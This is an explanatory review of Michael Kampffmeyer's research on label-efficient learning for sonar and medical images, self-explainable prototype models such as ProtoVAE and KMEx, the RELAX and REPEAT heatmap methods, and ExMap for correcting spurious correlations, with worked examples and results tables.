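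Training alternates between two tasks. In the first, the network groups all the patches, labelled or not, by their embeddings and learns to predict each patch's group. In the second, it learns to classify the few labelled patches. The unlabelled patches therefore help determine the boundaries between the classes.

Choi and colleagues found that with a tenth of the training data labelled, the method classified 67.6% of the test patches correctly, 7.0 percentage points more than a conventional method that also used unlabelled data. With all the labels it reached 74.7%, 4.7 points more than standard supervised training. Standard training with all the labels therefore reached about 70%, only slightly more than the new method reached with a tenth of them.

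These figures come from a test with the same number of patches in each class. In the real recordings, more than 97% of patches are background, so if even a small share of those were mistaken for fish, the false alarms could outnumber the real schools. The method would need to be tested on complete recordings before being used for stock estimates.

Patches also give only a rough outline of a school. In *Deep Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation in Multi-Frequency Echosounder Data*, Choi, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2023) classified every pixel in the sandeel data. With 40% of the labels, their method did about as well as a supervised one that used all of them. The reduction in labels is smaller than in the earlier study, but the task is harder and more useful for measuring schools.

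### Problems with common methods

Two papers that Kampffmeyer co-wrote for CVPR 2023, a major computer vision conference, examine weaknesses in methods that other researchers use to save labels.

*Hubs* are points that are among the nearest neighbours of many others. They are common when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and they cause errors in any method that classifies by distance. If one of the few labelled examples is a hub, images from other classes end up closest to it and get the wrong label. *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (2023) introduced noHub, which spreads the embeddings over the surface of a sphere while keeping similar images close together. It works on a whole batch of unlabelled test images at once.

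In one set of results with a simple classifier, noHub reached 82.1% accuracy, compared with 79.9% when the embeddings were only scaled to length 1, and a measure of hubness fell from 1.04 to 0.29. But fewer hubs didn't always mean higher accuracy. Another method, ReRep, reached 80.9% with a hubness of 1.63, and a variant of noHub with fewer hubs than the original was about one percentage point less accurate.

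The other paper is about clustering objects that have several views, such as a photograph and a written description. Contrastive alignment, a popular technique, gives the views of one object similar embeddings and pushes the embeddings of different objects apart. Trosten, Løkse and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Effects of Self-supervision and Contrastive Alignment in Deep Multi-view Clustering* that this can make clusters harder to separate, and that the problem gets worse with more views.

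For example, suppose colour photographs distinguish lemons from limes, but black-and-white ones don't. If the embeddings of the two views have to match, the colour embeddings must lose that distinction too. Adding more views makes it more likely that at least one of them can't distinguish some pair of classes.

Consistent with the proof, alignment reduced performance in experiments on datasets with many views. Every method Trosten and colleagues tested still benefited from some form of learning from unlabelled data. The finding about alignment matters most for data such as satellite images, where several instruments record the same place and one may miss what another detects.

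### Large pretrained models

Many researchers now use foundation models to deal with the shortage of labels. The best-known example in segmentation is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023. A user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and SAM outlines it. If a model like this can outline any organ, ADNet and TPM seem largely unnecessary.

Researchers have adapted SAM to medical scans. *Improved Baselines with Synchronized Encoding for Universal Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) introduced one such version, SyncSAM, at the same MICCAI conference as TPM. A reviewer called its performance on large medical datasets strong, particularly in zero-shot use. Given TPM's scores on CT, SyncSAM looks like an attractive alternative.

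Prompting SAM with a click or a box also takes expert work, and SAM normally needs a prompt for each object. Hansen and her co-authors objected to the earlier few-shot tests for this reason. ADNet and TPM need only one outlined slice, which serves for every later patient. SAM was also trained on photographs, which are very unlike four-frequency sonar recordings.

The published results for TPM can't show which approach is better. Reviewers complained that the paper compared TPM only with the ADNet family. Kim and colleagues replied that they wanted to open up new directions rather than get the highest score, and promised to compare it with other leading methods in future work. Specialised methods have continued to appear, including the one in *Beyond Euclidean Prototypes* (2026), which cites ADNet.

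Kampffmeyer has worked on both foundation models and specialised few-shot methods. He helped to build THOR, a foundation model, and his few-shot methods also start from pretrained networks. ADNet starts from a network pretrained on MS-COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photographs, so it needed no labelled scans for training but did depend on labels from elsewhere. The practical question for a hospital is how much a specialised method adds to the best available pretrained model. To answer it, researchers would have to test both on the same scans and measure how much of a radiologist's time each takes, including time spent clicking.

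## Models that explain their own decisions

### Two ways to explain a prediction

A doctor who disagrees with a model's reading of a scan needs to know how the model produced it. Post-hoc explanations are computed by a separate method for a finished model, often as a heatmap that colours each pixel of the image by how much it mattered. A self-explainable model computes its prediction from the same elements that it displays as the explanation, such as distances to prototypes. Kampffmeyer has worked on both approaches and co-written arguments for each.

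The argument for self-explainable models is that their explanations come from the calculation itself. In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023), Gautam, Boubekki, Kampffmeyer (the last author) and colleagues consider this more dependable for health care, criminal justice and finance. Following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, they argue that post-hoc methods are unreliable and vary too much. If two methods highlight different parts of the same scan, a doctor has no easy way to tell which heatmap matches what the model did.

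Post-hoc methods have the advantage of working on existing models, so a hospital can keep its most accurate one. *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021), which Kampffmeyer also co-authored, notes that self-explainable models may predict less well and don't explain embeddings. The lack of explanations for embeddings matters for foundation models such as THOR, whose main product is embeddings for other people to use.

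### ProtoVAE

Early models could lose a lot of accuracy. ProtoPNet, a well-known model from 2019, uses pieces of its training images as prototypes. In *ProtoVAE*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. ProtoPNet classified 67.8% correctly, compared with 83.9% for an ordinary network with the same encoder (the part that turns an image into an embedding).

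"ProtoVAE: A Trustworthy Self-Explainable Prototypical Variational Model" (2022), which Kampffmeyer co-authored, proposes that a self-explainable model should be transparent, diverse and trustworthy. A model is transparent if it bases its predictions on concepts that people can view, and diverse if those concepts don't repeat one another. It is trustworthy if it is as accurate as an ordinary model and its explanations are stable and reflect what influenced the prediction.

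Their own model, ProtoVAE, includes a decoder, a network that turns embeddings back into images, so it can generate images of its prototypes instead of using training images. A term in the training objective makes the prototypes of each class point in different directions, so they don't all end up in the middle of the class. ProtoVAE reached 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the ordinary network.

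Later tests by Gautam and some of the same co-authors were less favourable to ProtoVAE. With a larger encoder on STL-10, another collection of photographs, it scored 85.6% and the ordinary network 91.8%. Training ProtoVAE on CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits, took about 12.5 hours, while their next method, KMEx, took 66 minutes, including training the network it explains.

### KMEx

KMEx turns a trained network into a self-explainable one without retraining it. It keeps the encoder and makes two changes:

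1. It runs k-means on the embeddings of each class's training images. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats. The final centres are the class's prototypes.
2. It replaces the network's last layer with a simple rule: a new image gets the class of the nearest prototype.

Suppose the classes are birds and planes, with two prototypes each. Three perched birds have the embeddings (1, 5), (1, 6) and (1, 7), and three flying birds have (9, 5), (9, 6) and (9, 7). K-means puts the bird prototypes at (1, 6) and (9, 6). Three planes in the air have the embeddings (5, 5), (5, 6) and (5, 7), and three on the ground have (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 2). The plane prototypes are therefore (5, 6) and (5, 1).

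A new image at (8, 4) is 2.2 from the flying-bird prototype, 3.6 from the planes in the air, 4.2 from the planes on the ground and 7.3 from the perched birds. KMEx classifies it as a bird and displays the training photograph closest to the flying-bird prototype, here the photograph at (9, 6). With only one prototype per class, KMEx would have wrongly classified the image as a plane. The average bird is at (5, 6), in the middle of the flying planes, and the average plane is at (5, 3.5), which is closer to the new image.

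On seven datasets, KMEx's accuracy was never more than 0.3 percentage points below the original network's. Gautam and colleagues also compared the models' explanations, which researchers had mostly judged by eye. They counted unused prototypes, those that were never the closest match for any training image. They measured how far each model's heatmaps differed from the ordinary network's, with 0 meaning identical. To test robustness, they gradually replaced the least important pixels with noise and recorded how well the predicted class held up, with 1 as the best score.

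The table gives their results for QuickDraw, a set of simple sketches in ten classes. All five models use the same type of encoder. FLINT trains a second network to interpret the first.

| Model | Accuracy | Unused prototypes | Heatmap difference | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.5% | – | – | 0.688 |
| FLINT | 87.3% | 23.0% | 0.783 | 0.108 |
| ProtoPNet | 87.8% | 15.6% | 0.898 | 0.667 |
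| ProtoVAE | 85.1% | 56.1% | 0.716 | 0.129 |
| KMEx | 86.6% | 0% | 0.088 | 0.686 |

Unused prototypes are a serious problem in the older models because they give anyone studying the prototypes a false idea of how these models work. They made up more than half of ProtoVAE's prototypes on QuickDraw and about 70% of ProtoPNet's on CelebA.

Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that KMEx leads on two of the measures largely because of its design. K-means is unlikely to produce an empty group, and most of the heatmap calculation happens in the encoder, which KMEx doesn't change. KMEx also doesn't make explanations more robust. On CelebA it scored 0.616 for robustness, below the ordinary network's 0.671 and ProtoVAE's 0.832.

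### What a prototype leaves unexplained

KMEx makes the last step of a prediction easy to check because anyone can see which prototype was closest. But the encoder is the same black box as before, and the prototype doesn't show why the encoder placed the image near it. The encoder might place a scan near a cancer prototype because both contain a similar tumour or because both came from the same scanner, and the doctor would see the same pair of images in either case.

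In one KMEx example from STL-10, a test photograph of a bird matched a bird prototype, which looks like a sensible reason for the prediction, but a heatmap of the match highlighted part of the sky as well as the head, beak and eyes. In a preliminary experiment on 200 bird species, Gautam and colleagues made prototypes from small pieces of images, and some showed only background. They concluded that the model had learned to use the background as a clue.

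The heatmap in the STL-10 example came from prototypical relevance propagation, which works backwards through the encoder to find the pixels behind a match. KMEx's prototypes don't identify those pixels, so it still needs a heatmap method. The dispute between the two approaches is partly about different steps of the same prediction, and a hospital could reasonably want both steps explained.

### Redundant prototypes

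Prototypes can also fail by becoming copies of one another. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference that Kampffmeyer co-authored, studies this in self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. The prototypes serve as targets, and the network learns to match different versions of the same image to the same prototypes. They don't stand for named classes and aren't used as explanations.

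The researchers counted two prototypes as duplicates if the angle between them was less than about 13 degrees. DINO, a widely used training method, started with 60,000 prototypes but ended with only 908 distinct ones. CARP, a related method, kept 7,052 of 65,536. CAPI kept all but one of its 16,384. The researchers found a clue to the cause in CAPI's design, which partly separates prototype training from encoder training.

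Most methods train the encoder and the prototypes together to reduce the same error. Moving the prototypes closer together easily reduces this error, even if the encoder learns nothing useful from it. Arteaga and colleagues therefore separated the training of the two completely. Their version estimates the prototypes from the embeddings alone, as the centres of a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, and then trains the encoder with the prototypes held fixed. The duplicate prototypes disappeared, even when the researchers required an angle of at least 60 degrees between prototypes.

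More distinct prototypes didn't always improve the network. On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of photographs in 8,142 classes, many of them rare, the change raised CARP's accuracy from 45.9% to 48.9% but lowered DINO's from 45.3% to 36.2%. The researchers attribute DINO's drop to its sensitivity to settings they had tuned on another dataset. When they moved CARP's networks to new tasks, the change hardly affected average accuracy.

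KMEx also computes its prototypes separately from the encoder, so it avoids this cause of duplication. But even a varied set of prototypes can include pieces of sky, and the ICLR paper doesn't test whether distinct prototypes make better explanations.

### RELAX and REPEAT

RELAX explains the encoder's output, the embedding, directly. It hides random parts of the image and checks how much the embedding changes. If it changes a lot, the hidden part was important. Most heatmap methods trace a single number, such as the score for "dog", back to the pixels, but an embedding has no single score to trace.

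The score of a pixel is an average over N random masks:

R = (1/N) × Σ s(h, hₙ) × Mₙ

Here h is the embedding of the whole image, hₙ is the embedding with mask n applied, and s is the cosine similarity between them. Mₙ is 1 if the pixel is visible under that mask, 0 if it is hidden, and in between at the mask's soft edges. A pixel scores highly if the embedding stays similar to h whenever that pixel is visible.

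For example, a picture of a bird against the sky might be tested with four masks, giving a similarity of 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the bird, 0.3 with only the sky and 0.2 with neither. A bird pixel then scores (0.9 + 0.8) / 4, or about 0.43, and a sky pixel scores (0.9 + 0.3) / 4, or 0.30. The calculation doesn't use any labels, such as "bird".

Wickstrøm and colleagues used 3,000 masks per image. They report that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability, but their formula requires about 26,500 masks for that bound. With 3,000 masks, the formula gives an error below about 0.03 at the same probability.

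The researchers tested whether RELAX's highest-scoring pixel fell on an object that people had marked. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, it did for 72.6% of images, compared with 67.1% for the best alternative. The advantage was larger for SimCLR, a network trained without labels (68.7% against 60.1%). The researchers also asked 13 people to choose the best explanation for each of ten images. RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes, and a version that leaves out uncertain pixels got 29.

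These tests favour heatmaps that cover the object, which is where people expect a network to look. If the network was using the background, a correct heatmap would score lower and probably get fewer votes. The researchers also checked whether the highlighted pixels helped to classify the image. RELAX did well again, but they used a different network, AlexNet, as the classifier. The result therefore shows that the pixels contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the original encoder relied on them.

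*A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2022) applies RELAX to a system that finds similar CT images of the liver. The system compares embeddings and has no class score to explain, so RELAX shows which parts of a scan influenced its embedding.

RELAX also estimates the uncertainty of each pixel's importance score from how much the similarities vary between masks. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024), which Kampffmeyer and Jenssen co-authored, argues for measuring the uncertainty about whether the pixel is important instead. If any pixel scoring above 2 is important, then pixels scoring 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2 are both clearly important, even though the second score is much less exact.

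REPEAT runs RELAX ten times with new random masks. In each run, it marks a pixel as important if the pixel's score is above the average for the image. The pixel's uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that it is important. In the simplest version, p is the fraction of runs that mark the pixel as important, so a pixel marked in all ten runs has an uncertainty of 0, one marked in seven has 0.21, and one marked in five has the maximum, 0.25.

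The published method differs slightly because it weights each "important" mark by the pixel's score relative to the highest score in the image. This helps to rank the important pixels but distorts the uncertainty estimate. A pixel that passes in all ten runs with half the top score gets a p of 0.5, which is the maximum uncertainty, even though the runs agree that it is important.

Wickstrøm and colleagues still found large improvements over RELAX and three other methods. In one test they gave the network random weights, which should make the uncertainty map more disordered, but only REPEAT's map changed that way. In another they mixed everyday photographs with satellite images, which should have higher uncertainty. REPEAT scored 1.000 with one type of encoder and 0.973 with another, where 1 is perfect separation of the two kinds of image and 0.5 is guessing.

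RELAX scored 0.000 in the same test, meaning it separated the two kinds of image perfectly but in the wrong direction, with lower uncertainty for the unfamiliar ones. Satellite images are also very different from everyday photographs, and a hospital would need a method that detects subtler changes, such as scans from a new machine.

### Using heatmaps to correct a model

Explanations are more useful if they help someone fix the model. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) uses heatmaps to deal with spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to its meaning.

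A standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A network can therefore classify most of the images correctly using only the background. An ordinary network averaged 98.1% accuracy but only 76.8% in its worst group, the combination of bird and background where it was least accurate.

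Researchers can correct this by retraining on equal numbers of images from each group, but someone has to label the backgrounds first. ExMap estimates the groups without background labels. It makes a heatmap for each image in a validation set, which is kept apart from training, and clusters the heatmaps. Images in which the network used similar features should end up in the same cluster. ExMap then combines the clusters with the class labels to get the estimated groups.

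An existing method called DFR then retrains the network's last layer on a balanced sample of these groups. The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Klaus-Robert Müller, Kampffmeyer's host in Berlin, helped develop.

The table shows accuracy in the worst group. GEORGE is an earlier method that clusters embeddings rather than heatmaps, and here it uses the same retraining. The last column shows results for DFR with the true groups.

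| Dataset | Misleading clue | Ordinary network | GEORGE | ExMap | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Coloured digits | Colour | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars | Background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars | Nearby object | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

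ExMap improved greatly on the ordinary network but beat GEORGE by only 0.8 to 2.3 points, so most of the improvement came from estimating groups and retraining, which both methods do. The heatmaps helped much more when two clues were misleading at once, as in the full version of UrbanCars, where a car can have both an unusual background and an unusual object beside it. Accuracy on such images was 69.0 points below average for the ordinary network, 63.4 for GEORGE, 30.7 for ExMap and 14.2 when the true groups were used.

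The method still needs class labels for the validation images, which must include the rare cases. If a hospital had no scans of healthy patients from a particular machine, clustering couldn't create that group. Waterbirds meets this requirement well because its validation set splits both landbirds and waterbirds evenly between the two backgrounds. CelebA is harder, with blond men in only 182 of its 19,867 validation images. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that ExMap struggled when people or other birds appeared beside the main bird.

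The problem also occurs in medicine. In a 2022 conference paper, Gautam, Höhne, Hansen, Jenssen and Kampffmeyer used prototypes and heatmaps to show the risk of unbalanced training data in diagnosis from chest X-rays.

### Public statements about AI

Kampffmeyer's EU Research article on MedEx covers the opportunities of medical AI, while his papers are more specific about its problems. In *ExMap*, he and two co-authors call resistance to spurious correlations "an important first step" towards fair, transparent and reliable AI in safety-critical work. They warn against judging a model only by its average accuracy and consider looking for its weaknesses as important as showing its strengths. In the KMEx paper, he and his co-authors write that numerical measures can't replace people inspecting the explanations themselves, because explanations are subjective.

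He has also co-written a talk about AI at sea with Elisabeth Wetzer, Nils Olav Handegard and Jenssen, for a congress in the Faroe Islands in May 2026. In the abstract, on NR's website, they call AI's role in understanding the underwater world "transformative". Their examples are the two sonar methods for sandeel and newer work that adapts foundation models to sonar data. They say the adapted models perform strongly with very few labels.
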